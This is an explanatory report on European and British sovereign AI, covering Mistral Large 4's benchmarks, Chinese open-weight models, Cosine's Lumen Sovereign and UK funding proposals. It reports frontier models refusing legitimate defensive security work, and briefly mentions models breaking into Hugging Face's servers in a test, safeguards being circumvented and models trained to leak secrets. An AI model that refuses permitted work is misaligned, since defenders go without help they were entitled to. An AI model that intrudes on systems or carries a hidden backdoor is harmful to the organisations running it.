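The gap is more serious in programming jobs that run for hours, because errors accumulate. If a single mistake ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes about 13 per cent. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, but small differences in reliability at each step still lead to larger differences in how many long jobs they finish.

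Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models 66 tasks to carry out by typing commands on a computer, and automatic tests check whether they succeeded. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Mistral's Large 4 scored 41 per cent. Mistral paid for a blind comparison in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78 per cent of cases.

Large 4 compares much better with other open models. The table shows results, in per cent, from Mistral's own announcement. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's changes, and the Cyber Index measures how well a model finds and fixes security flaws.

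| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41 | 19.7 | 51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 17.8 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 19.3 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 17.3 | 41 |

On this basis Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its leads are tiny. Its one-point lead on Terminal-Bench and its 0.4-point lead over DeepSeek on FrontierCode, which has 132 tasks, each amount to less than one task. Mistral's comparison also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. A fairer conclusion is that in late October Large 4 was level with the best open-weight models for coding. It also used 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, an advantage for a company that runs agents all day.

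#### Finding software flaws

A gap in ability matters most in defensive security, the work that made Mythos 5 so sought after. Artificial Analysis (2026) built its Cyber Index from three benchmarks to measure this work. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular", but it ranks third among open models on his company's own chart, at 51 per cent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56.

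Mistral's most impressive figure is 82 per cent on a test that requires a model to reproduce and then repair a real vulnerability. No model scored higher. Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task, so the result does not show that Large 4 is more skilled than they are, and Maier regards it as partly a measure of refusal policy.

For a defender, though, a model that refuses security work is no more useful than one that fails at it. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but switched to an open model from Z.ai after they refused much of the work. Similarly, a German grid operator without access to Mythos might get more security work out of Large 4 than out of Fable 5.2, even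 though Fable is more capable. An organisation with Mythos, such as ENISA, has less reason to switch.

The same openness helps attackers. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it measured. Maier points out that anyone with the weights can remove this behaviour by training the model further, and the refusal figure does not cover that case.

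### A stronger Chinese model or a weaker European one?

A European user who wants a model that nobody can switch off can choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 on the Intelligence Index, or Mistral's Large 4, which scores 26. Amazon's Ergo has also been an option since 1 December and is probably stronger than Large 4.

One of the two security reasons Stock gave Nolan for avoiding Chinese models is that they may become subject to export controls. But Stock also said that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", so controls could block access only to later versions. Mistral could also stop publishing its weights.

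His stronger argument is that a developer could train a model to leak secrets from a company's systems. Inspecting the weights cannot rule out this risk or hidden biases. The danger depends on what the user allows the model to do. A programming agent with access to the internet and the company's passwords could send secrets out, but a model on an isolated machine could not. Even an isolated model could write code with a hidden weakness, so somebody would need to check its work. Stock cited no case in which a Chinese open-weight model had done either, and he was promoting a competitor. Mistral has added GLM-5.3 to the Z.ai models on its own platform, so it evidently considers the risk manageable for at least some customers.

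The same things could in principle be hidden in a French model. But Mistral is subject to European courts and regulators, has European governments among its customers, and would probably not survive if a deliberate leak were discovered. A ministry can demand answers from Mistral about how it trained Large 4, but has little power to make Moonshot reply.

The security argument for using the Chinese models is that weaker tools miss more flaws. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can find flaws in a hospital's software that Large 4 would miss, avoiding the DeepSeek model on security grounds leaves the hospital less safe. However, a model with a higher general score is not necessarily better at finding flaws. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and The Next Web reported that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

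The sensible choice therefore depends on the job. For an agent that reads a ministry's email and can connect to the internet, Large 4 is better, because the work is fairly easy and a leak would be disastrous. For scanning a power company's code on a machine with no outside connection, the strongest available model is better, wherever it comes from, as long as engineers check its repairs. The company could also scan the code with both a Chinese model and Large 4, since one may catch what the other misses. Both are free to download, and the main expense is the hardware, which can usually run either.

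## Lumen Sovereign and the British government's AI programme

British banks and defence companies may soon be able to install a British AI model on their own machines instead of a French or Chinese one. On 8 June 2026, four days before the US order, the London start-up Cosine announced that it would build the model, Lumen Sovereign, with advice from some of the country's largest companies and time on a public supercomputer. By early December it had published neither the model nor any test results. Cosine's known computing budget is far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, but might be enough to turn an existing model into a good specialised one.

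### What Cosine promised

Alistair Pullen, Yang Li and Sam Stenner founded Cosine in 2022. It had raised just $8 million by June, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI*. Its AI for programmers covers old languages such as COBOL, Fortran and Ada. British banking and defence systems still run on these languages, and most AI tools handle them badly.

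Lumen Sovereign is meant to be a coding model that can work on long jobs by itself. But Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) says the company reserves only about a third of the computing time for difficult software problems. The rest is for work such as testing defences against hackers, investigating suspected money laundering and coordinating clinical trials. Customers will be able to run the model on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks.

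The backers include BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest, BAE Systems, Babcock, PwC, the stock exchange group LSEG and the Alan Turing Institute, as well as the British arms of Thales, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech. Vodafone Business joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The companies signed memoranda of understanding, not orders. Under its memorandum, LSEG (2026) will help define what the model is for and how secure it must be. In the same statement, LSEG defended firms' freedom to choose technology providers "without undue restrictions", so it has not committed to a British one.

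### What exists so far

In June Cosine planned to deliver the model in late 2026, and in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (1 July 2026) it still hoped to finish by the end of the year. Its home page, *Sovereign AI you control*, now offers versions with 1 trillion and 200 billion parameters from the first quarter of 2027. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* gives a more detailed timetable, with early access for coalition members in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch the following quarter. Cosine could therefore still finish training on time, but ordinary customers will have to wait until 2027.

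The University of Bristol, which runs the supercomputer, wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that Cosine was training the model. Some partners may already have tried an early version, but neither they nor Cosine has published results. In late November, Cosine listed new partnerships on its blog but no release of the model.

The best evidence of what the company can do is an earlier model, Lumen Outpost, which Cosine made by training the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 further on its own data. Cosine's *Lumen Outpost Benchmark Report* (2026) gives results for 13 programming languages on a test that Cosine designed. For the part of the test that covers rare and old languages, Cosine's *Lumen Outpost* reports scores of 53.9 per cent for Outpost, 48.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 47.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cosine improved the Chinese model by almost six points, but Kimi was already slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. The result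 suggests that the company is good at adapting a strong model, which is much cheaper than making one.

### From scratch, or built on another model?

According to FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026), Cosine would build Lumen Sovereign "from scratch", unlike companies that adapt open-source models, and would use data developed in-house for every stage of training.

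Cosine's technical description, published the same day, suggests something different. The company planned to take a "known-good" mixture-of-experts design, the type Mistral Large 4 also uses, and "upcycle" it to a larger size through "continual pre-training". Upcycling usually means copying the trained experts of an existing model into a bigger one, then training the copies until they specialise. Continual pre-training also requires an already trained model.

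Cosine has not named a starting model. It is probably not Kimi K2.6, because the plan is to expand Lumen Sovereign to between 192 and 256 experts, and Kimi K2.6 already has 384, according to Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27*. Cosine might have trained a smaller model of its own and then enlarged it, in which case "from scratch" would be a fair description. But its computing budget makes it more likely that it started from somebody else's weights.

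### Four days of Isambard-AI

In April the government gave Cosine 500,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to IT Brief UK's *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (2026). A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Isambard-AI has 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, so Cosine's allocation is equivalent to just under four days' use of the whole machine.

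That is generous by the standards of British public computing, but not exceptional. Small companies can normally get up to 20,000 hours through a fast-track scheme, according to University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a university project on models for Welsh and other UK languages that used more than half a million hours to study how much models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise it.

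Mistral Large 4 is a good comparison because Cosine's planned model is almost exactly the same size, with the same 49 billion parameters active for each token. If Mistral's 3,800 processors ran throughout the two months of training, they used roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours, 11 times Cosine's allocation. Mistral's chips are also newer, and each does more than twice as much work in an hour as Cosine's, so Mistral probably used over 20 times as much computing power as Cosine has.

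American laboratories rarely disclose how much computing power they use for their best models. One yardstick is the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the Biden administration's abandoned export rule for model weights. A GH200 can perform just under 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run project gets about 40 per cent of that. Cosine's allocation then comes to:

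500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

This is about 140 times less than the threshold, which the best current models have probably passed.

Cosine may get more computing time. In June the government doubled the amount for start-ups backed by its Sovereign AI fund, but did not specify how much each would get. In its first three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to provide that many, even if it served no one else. If Cosine's allocation doubled, it would still be less than a tenth of the computing time Mistral used.

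### What Cosine can realistically build

Thomson Reuters, the information company, recently improved two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models with modest resources. According to its *Thomson Technical Report*, a team of at most 36 people did the work in three months, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any time. That is at most about 800,000 GPU-hours, on faster chips than Cosine's. The resulting models are especially good at professional tasks such as legal work and remain useful for general ones.

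Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who leads AI research at Thomson Reuters, was sceptical about starting from scratch. He said in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive". He was promoting his own team's alternative, but even a tenth of that sum would be beyond Cosine's means. Renting 500,000 GPU-hours would cost only $2.5 million, even at $5 an hour.

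New teams can train strong models of this size from scratch if they have enough money. Microsoft AI (2026) did so with MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model, and reported that it solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. But Microsoft can spend billions of dollars on computing.

If Cosine starts from a strong open-weight model, it can probably build a good tool for old programming languages and British regulation. A bank might use it to translate a COBOL payments program into a modern language without sending any code outside the bank. If Cosine really starts from scratch, the result will probably be weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 4, which anyone can already download. In both cases, "frontier" is an exaggeration, at least on the budget Cosine has announced.

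### How much of it is British?

Cosine promised "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", which is not true of the chips, because they come from Nvidia, an American company. The GH200's central processor uses designs from Arm in Cambridge, but the US government could still block replacements for the chips in Bristol. Customers who install the model will also need powerful chips of their own, most likely from Nvidia.

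The **data centre** is the most British part. The public paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, and a British university runs it. After training, where the model runs depends on the customer. An installation at a BAE Systems site would stay under British control, while one on an American company's cloud could be subject to a US order like the one in June.

Access to the weights matters most for continuity of service, because an installed copy would keep working whatever the US government or Cosine decided, even if Cosine had built it on a Chinese model. Cosine published Outpost's weights but does not appear to have promised the same for Lumen Sovereign. Customers who only rent Lumen Sovereign would depend on a small company that might go bankrupt.

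The training data is harder to judge. Cosine has assembled material on more than 30 kinds of regulated work. Even its small budget is enough to train a model of this size on about two trillion tokens, far more text than a start-up could write. "In-house" therefore presumably means that Cosine collected the data or generated it with other models. If Cosine started from another developer's weights, the model also reflects that developer's training data.

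Cosine is based in London, but the government does not expect its start-ups to hire only British staff, and offers them fast-tracked visas for foreign specialists. This is sensible, since employing a French engineer in London does not give France a way to switch the model off. The greater danger is that a richer laboratory will hire Cosine's best people.

Cosine is partly foreign-owned. Its investors include the American start-up programme Y Combinator and the European venture firm Lakestar. In April the British state had only an option to invest in the next funding round. If an American company bought Cosine, future versions of Lumen Sovereign could come under US law, though ministers could try to block the sale under the National Security and Investment Act.

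An installed copy of Lumen Sovereign would pass Martin Wrigley's switch-off test, but so would a copy of Mistral Large 4 or Outpost. Lumen Sovereign's advantage over them would be a supplier that knows British rules and answers to British courts. That matters a lot to a defence company that cannot accept a Chinese model, but less to a bank that wants to summarise loan files.

### What the government is buying

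Cosine's computing time comes from the £500 million Sovereign AI programme, which announced its first companies on 16 April. Its fund buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million in start-ups and can offer them up to a million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. The £500 million is part of a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing (Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026)).

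On 8 June, the day Cosine announced its coalition, the government published a separate plan for chips and other hardware, the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). The table lists the plan's main parts.

| Part of the £1.1 billion Hardware Plan | Sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million | A machine with several types of chip, due in 2030; includes £400 million for specialised chips |
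| Innovation programme | £120 million | Prototypes, research and a testing laboratory |
| Skills | £80 million | Student bursaries and doctoral training |
| Venture fund | Up to £150 million | Stakes in British hardware companies, through a fund led by the American investor Playground Global |

These four sums make up the £1.1 billion, so the Sovereign AI fund's £500 million seems to be separate money, although the fund will also invest in chip companies. The real total is about £1.6 billion, not the £2.75 billion you would get by adding the headline figures of £500 million, £400 million, £750 million and £1.1 billion. The government had already announced £100 million of the chip purchases before June, and only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026).

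Edinburgh's planned supercomputer also costs £750 million, but it is a different machine, mainly for scientific simulations, and the money is not part of the Hardware Plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, published after the change of prime minister, describes a £1.1 billion plan that appears to be the June plan under a new name.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the £400 million for chips in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026). The government wanted to award the first £150 million in the summer as an "advance market commitment", a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. A start-up can show this promise to investors when it raises money to finish the chip. The other £250 million is for more specialised hardware later. British companies must compete for both,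 and may well have their chips made abroad because, according to the plan, the most advanced factories are concentrated in a few places overseas.

The Sovereign AI fund's cash has not grown. Its website still listed £500 million in October, so the main addition is the extra computing time announced in June. Smaller schemes exist alongside the fund. National Technology News' *UK government launches £500m Sovereign AI fund* mentions a £282 million package of research support. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* describes £96 million of research contracts worth up to £5 million each, which may overlap with that package. According to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, the fund also hoped to start a programme for datasets and laboratories later in 2026, worth up to $215 million (about £160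 million). The programme still needed approval.

Little of this money will help Cosine finish Lumen Sovereign. The new supercomputer will arrive about three years after the model's planned launch, and most of the Hardware Plan is for companies that make chips. Most British users will keep renting foreign models in the meantime.

### Who is responsible now?

Liz Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ran these programmes until July, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister and the department closed. Kanishka Narayan, who had been its junior minister for AI, now attends cabinet. He works in both the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

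The Cabinet Office seems to have taken the lead on the Sovereign AI fund. In August, it announced an investment in a joint press release with Narayan and the business department (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026). In November, it announced another, in the chip designer Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). However, press releases are weak evidence of who controls a budget, and it is less clear which department now manages the Hardware Plan.

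Narayan's seat at cabinet should help him when AI competes with other priorities for money. But each of his two departments could leave awkward questions to the other. In March Ian Murray, a minister in the old department, told Parliament that the department had made no central assessment of the US Cloud Act, which lets American authorities request data from providers under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. Using a British model would do little to protect files that a government office keeps on an American company's cloud, and it is unclear which of Narayan's departments should now examine that risk.

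## British calls for home-built AI, July to November 2026

Between July and November 2026, five British bodies published proposals to make the country less dependent on American AI. They were a parliamentary committee, a group of technology companies, the government's science advisers, a trade body and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. All five thought ministers were doing too little, but they disagreed about what was missing. Some wanted a British model, and others wanted a plan, more data centres or more influence abroad.

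### MPs lose faith in "leverage"

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, as Starmer's government was leaving office. The inquiry began in April 2025 and covered the use of British science in foreign policy generally, so AI was only one of its subjects. The June order gave the MPs a late example.

Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the MPs thought the order exposed the weakness of Britain relying on leverage instead of owning the whole AI stack, an approach Kendall had defended as technology secretary. They also cited the limits on OpenAI's newest models. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that Britain risked losing access "at the whim of its partners".

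Downing Street's failure to get an exemption in June 2026 partly supports her. But Kendall had in mind the influence that would come from supplying technology others could not easily replace, which takes years to build up. The refusal showed that Britain had too little leverage at the time, though it is weaker evidence that leverage can never work.

Both restrictions were also short. The order had ended a week before the report came out, and the limits on GPT-5.6 ended on 9 July, the day Onwurah presented the report to the Commons, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. The MPs could fairly treat the two cases as precedents, though no one had yet measured lasting harm from either.

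The committee's main recommendation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, was that the government explain "how it intends to define and pursue technology sovereignty". The committee did not ask for self-sufficiency. It wanted the explanation to cover the balance between domestic capabilities, dependence on individual trusted partners and membership of wider groups of allies. The MPs also wanted realistic aims for AI, quantum technology and space. They warned that without an overall plan Britain risked "substituting activity for strategy", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. An earlier government had a framework called "own-collaborate-access", which sorted technologies by whether Britain should own them, develop them with others or buy them in, but ministers later dropped it.

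eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* quotes the committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", yet two of the committee's three ingredients of sovereignty involve allies. The two views are compatible if ministers decide separately for each service whether to rely on allies. For example, a university can manage without an American research tool for 18 days, but an emergency department may not be able to manage without the software that sorts its patients.

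The MPs also said British technology companies move abroad because of a shortage of specialist funds, too few investors willing to lead large later funding rounds, and a small home market. This is a risk for any plan to rely on a British supplier, because a successful start-up may come under foreign control.

The day before the report, Oxford researchers including Robert Trager similarly told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

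### The £20 billion letter

In late September a group of executives asked Burnham and Narayan for at least £20 billion over five years. Their companies include Cosine, BT, PA Consulting, Leonardo, Telefónica Tech, Kainos, Sopra Steria and the computer maker HPE (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). They argued that countries without their own computing power, models and secure ways of using them would depend on "decisions, infrastructure and operating conditions elsewhere". The June order was one such decision, but the argument also covers a price rise or a power shortage abroad.

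Most of the money would go into computing power, electricity, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and important industries. The executives also wanted:

- financial backing for models developed under British leadership;
- changes to planning law and energy policy;
- long-term government contracts for AI companies;
- a fast purchasing route for urgent national needs.

The £20 billion is more than 12 times the roughly £1.6 billion the government had already committed through the Sovereign AI programme and the Hardware Plan. The executives want to combine public investment with private money and procurement guarantees, which resemble the advance market commitment for chips. A guarantee costs the state little extra if departments would have bought the service anyway, but it can become very expensive if they don't want it.

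At Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the executives' £20 billion programme (about $27 billion) would pay for a little over half a gigawatt of computing capacity. That is less than 60 per cent of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site in September, but more than 50 times that of the 10-megawatt site where Mistral trained Large 4. The programme would therefore be too small to match the leading American companies, but far larger than Britain would need for one respectable open-weight model.

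The sum makes more sense if it pays for running models for a whole country. If hospitals, ministries and arms companies all moved their AI work to British machines, they would need a great deal of capacity every day. The executives' case depends on how much of that work has to move. For routine tasks, a reserve for emergencies might be enough.

### What the Council means by sovereignty

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, had sent Narayan its own recommendations in July, and the government published them on 19 October. The Council sees sovereignty mainly as influence. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, it means having enough say over AI's development and use for Britain to pursue its national goals, gain economic and public benefits, and stay resilient under pressure.

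This is close to what the government had already said it wanted. Leong (2025), in *L Leong to B Kidron re AI Debate*, described the Sovereign AI Unit's mission as building Britain's ability to "access, influence and, where necessary, control" critical AI. Neither formula specifies when influence is enough and when control becomes necessary.

The Council's definition is also much broader than Martin Wrigley's test, which is only whether a foreign power could switch the technology off. A country could shape international standards, host successful AI companies and earn well from them, and still lose access to a hosted model overnight, a danger that only the resilience part of the Council's definition covers. If Britain ran downloaded foreign models on its own machines, it would pass Wrigley's test but have almost no say in what the next models can do.

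The Council's main worry was economic. It warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer", a country that pays well for a technology it cannot shape. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) lists four recommendations for the government: map the country's AI infrastructure; have one official coordinate investment decisions; strengthen skills, research and access to data; and test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the best foreign ones.

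The map could be quite useful. A hospital may buy dictation software from a British company without knowing that the software sends every recording to an American model. If the map included dependencies like this, it would show which services would fail together, unlike a list of data centres and research groups.

The trials are the most practical of the four ideas. The Council suggested reserving time on national supercomputers for them and considering an open-source model that the Turing Institute had proposed. A trial would show whether a British model was good enough for tasks such as summarising patients' records, before anyone spent billions assuming it was. It would also leave some public bodies with a working alternative.

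The Council and the committee disagree most clearly about relying on allies. The Council wants Britain to develop selected abilities at home and keep "trusted access" to leading models, while the MPs doubt that anyone can guarantee such access. The Council is probably right that giving up the best models would be a mistake, since British companies and security teams benefit from them when they are available. But the MPs' doubts matter more for services that have to run every day.

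### A plan in the Budget and a British model

A week before the autumn Budget, UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, called for the Budget to include a dedicated action plan for sovereign AI in place of the existing collection of schemes (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point supported the call. She said that "piecemeal funding announcements are tactical at best" and wanted the defence budget to cover the plan.

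The complaint about fragmentation is fair, because British AI funding is spread over so many overlapping schemes that the total is hard to work out. The government had pledged another £60 million for the £500 million Sovereign AI programme the week before. A single plan would at least show what the money was supposed to achieve, though it would not by itself settle whether Britain should build models, buy them or install existing ones.

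UKAI pointed to geopolitical uncertainty and recent cloud outages, which need different remedies. A second American provider would protect a British bank against an outage, but perhaps not against a US government order. A plan that treated both risks as "dependence on foreign technology" could easily spend money on the wrong backup.

George Williamson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, argued in October that Britain needed its own AI so that it did not depend on foreign systems that others could cut off, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). On 18 November the institute published a roadmap for a medium-sized British open-weight model, and planned to build the first version in late 2027.

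A medium-sized model is within Britain's means. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Suppose the model had 100 billion parameters, used all of them for every token, and learned from 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

At the speed assumed earlier for Cosine's project, this would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or a month on the whole Isambard-AI supercomputer. At $5 per GPU-hour, renting that capacity would cost around $21 million. The model size and amount of text are only illustrative, and the figure excludes staff, data, failed experiments and later training. Even a full cost ten times higher would be less than 1 per cent of the £20 billion in the executives' letter.

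A smaller model is also easier to install. A 100-billion-parameter model needs about a tenth as much memory as Mistral Large 4. A hospital could run it on one or two of the best current chips, so more hospitals could afford a copy that nobody else can switch off.

Comparable protection already exists, because anyone in Britain can download Large 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro today, and both will have successors by late 2027. A British model would therefore have to offer something more, such as better performance on British medical records, training data that a hospital could inspect, or a supplier that Parliament could question. Building one would also give Britain a team that knows how to train models, which would become much more valuable if foreign companies stopped publishing their models.

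The Tony Blair Institute proposed something similar in *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*. It wants a national laboratory for open-source AI, rather than a British competitor to the American chatbots, to help the country build useful tools, industries and public services. Unlike a project to build a single national model, the laboratory could improve whichever open model was best at the time. But Britain would be more exposed if good open models became scarce.

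### Why not compete with America and China?

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in July that Britain cannot out-build the United States or China. The figures support this, since those two countries already have about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Even the £20 billion programme would give Britain only about half a gigawatt by the early 2030s, and American companies will keep building in the meantime.

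In a briefing for a Lords debate on 23 July, the House of Lords Library noted that some experts consider complete digital sovereignty unrealistic and prefer international cooperation and wider use of open technology. It also found that Britain had never adopted an explicit sovereignty strategy, but had developed some abilities at home and relied on partners for the rest.

The best reply to Chatham House is that a backup does not have to be as good as the system it replaces. A hospital that loses its usual model needs one that can summarise a referral letter, and open-weight models can already do that. The Turing Institute proposed a medium-sized model and the Council spoke of selected abilities, so neither is trying to compete in the race that Chatham House thinks Britain would lose.

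The objection is stronger against the more ambitious claims. The executives promise "greater resilience and influence" to countries with their own compute and models. Countries can gain resilience at modest cost, but to influence the direction of frontier AI they probably need models that others want, and half a gigawatt may not be enough to produce them. A second-rate model is also a poor substitute for a frontier one in cyber defence, so Britain has little choice but to negotiate for access while it can get it.

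Training a British model competes for money with other forms of sovereignty, such as buying servers for hospitals that want to run existing models. For continuity of service, the servers are the better purchase as long as foreign developers keep publishing good models.

### Who would gain from the spending?

Several of the organisations recommending public money stand to gain from it. Cosine, the clearest case, signed a letter asking for financial support for British-led models while developing one. BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech, which also signed, belong to the coalition behind Cosine's Lumen Sovereign and might become customers or sell services around it. HPE built Isambard-AI and could compete to build new supercomputers. Consultants and IT firms such as PA Consulting, Kainos and Sopra Steria would have more government projects to bid for.

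Among these beneficiaries, HPE is American, Leonardo is Italian, Telefónica is Spanish and Sopra Steria is French. That does not make their advice wrong, and a British data centre built by a foreign company can still run under British control. But part of the money for a sovereign AI programme would go abroad, and ministers would need to check what each supplier could still switch off.

UKAI represents companies that sell AI, so a national plan with a large budget would help its members. The Turing Institute would probably lead the work on the model it recommends. It is also a partner in Lumen Sovereign, so it is involved in both of the main British model projects. Check Point sells security products and would benefit from higher spending on cyber defence.

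The committee and the Council stand to gain less than the companies. MPs do not receive the funds, although Onwurah has long campaigned for a clearer technology policy. The Council's members include academics and business people whose institutions might gain from more spending on research and skills, but its cheapest recommendations, the map and the coordinating official, would not enrich anyone. Both bodies also made more cautious proposals than the companies did. The price of the companies' proposals needs closer scrutiny, particularly since existing open-weight models already offer part of the protection they want the state to pay for.

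### How the government responded

Ministers have refused to publish a list of the abilities Britain must have at home, on grounds of national security. There is some sense in this, because the list would show adversaries where the country is vulnerable and suppliers where they could raise prices. But the committee found that secrecy left British industry unsure of the government's priorities and of how anyone would measure progress. The government could publish general criteria, such as how long an essential service may be interrupted, without naming any weaknesses.

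On funding, the government has mostly pointed to existing programmes. In a Lords debate after the block, a minister cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and one peer asked for a law that would let it delay or prevent the release of dangerous models in Britain. The minister replied that the institute had tested the models and that the government had given companies advice. A British power to block models might be justified for safety, but it would also allow one more government to interrupt customers' service.

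Burnham reorganised responsibility for AI soon after taking office. On 24 July he set up a taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented the taskforce as putting AI at the centre of government. On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This partly provides the coordination that the Council and UKAI wanted. But the committee's stated purpose is to use AI's opportunities and manage the technology safely, and reducing dependence on American models is at most part of that.

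The Budget in early November provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), this comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The new money is for security. It is separate from the £500 million Sovereign AI programme and does not pay for a second AI model for services such as hospitals.

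The government had good reason to put security first. On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. Three days later, Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). If attacks are increasing that quickly, losing access to the best defensive models will become more harmful.

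Ministers also plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require victims to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It could be used to require a tested replacement for any AI model that an essential service depends on, but the government's summary mentions no such duty. Some MPs have proposed an amendment that would require the government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy.

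So far the government has accepted much of the case for better coordination and more security spending, but it has not committed to anything like £20 billion. The Turing Institute published its roadmap about two weeks after the Budget, so any large sum for its model would probably have to come from existing programmes or a later Budget.

### If Washington repeated the June order

Suppose the Commerce Department sent Anthropic another letter in January 2027, this time about Claude Fable 5.2, and the company again switched the model off for everyone. A hospital in Leeds that used the model to summarise referral letters and mark the urgent ones would lose the service within hours, as would a bank in Edinburgh that used it to check suspicious payments. Neither could know whether it would return in 18 days or a year.

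The table estimates when each proposal could help, assuming that the government adopted it soon.

| Proposal | What would help the hospital or bank | Earliest realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | A plan that identifies essential services | No date; the plan alone keeps nothing running |
| Executives' letter | Faster purchasing of installed models; later, more British computing capacity | During 2027 for purchasing; probably 2028 or later for large new data centres |
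| Council for Science and Technology | A British model already on trial in the service | During 2027, only for organisations in a trial |
| UKAI | A plan with money for backups, if ministers include it | No date; depends on what the plan contains |
| Alan Turing Institute | An open-weight British model to install | Late 2027 at best; probably 2028 after testing |

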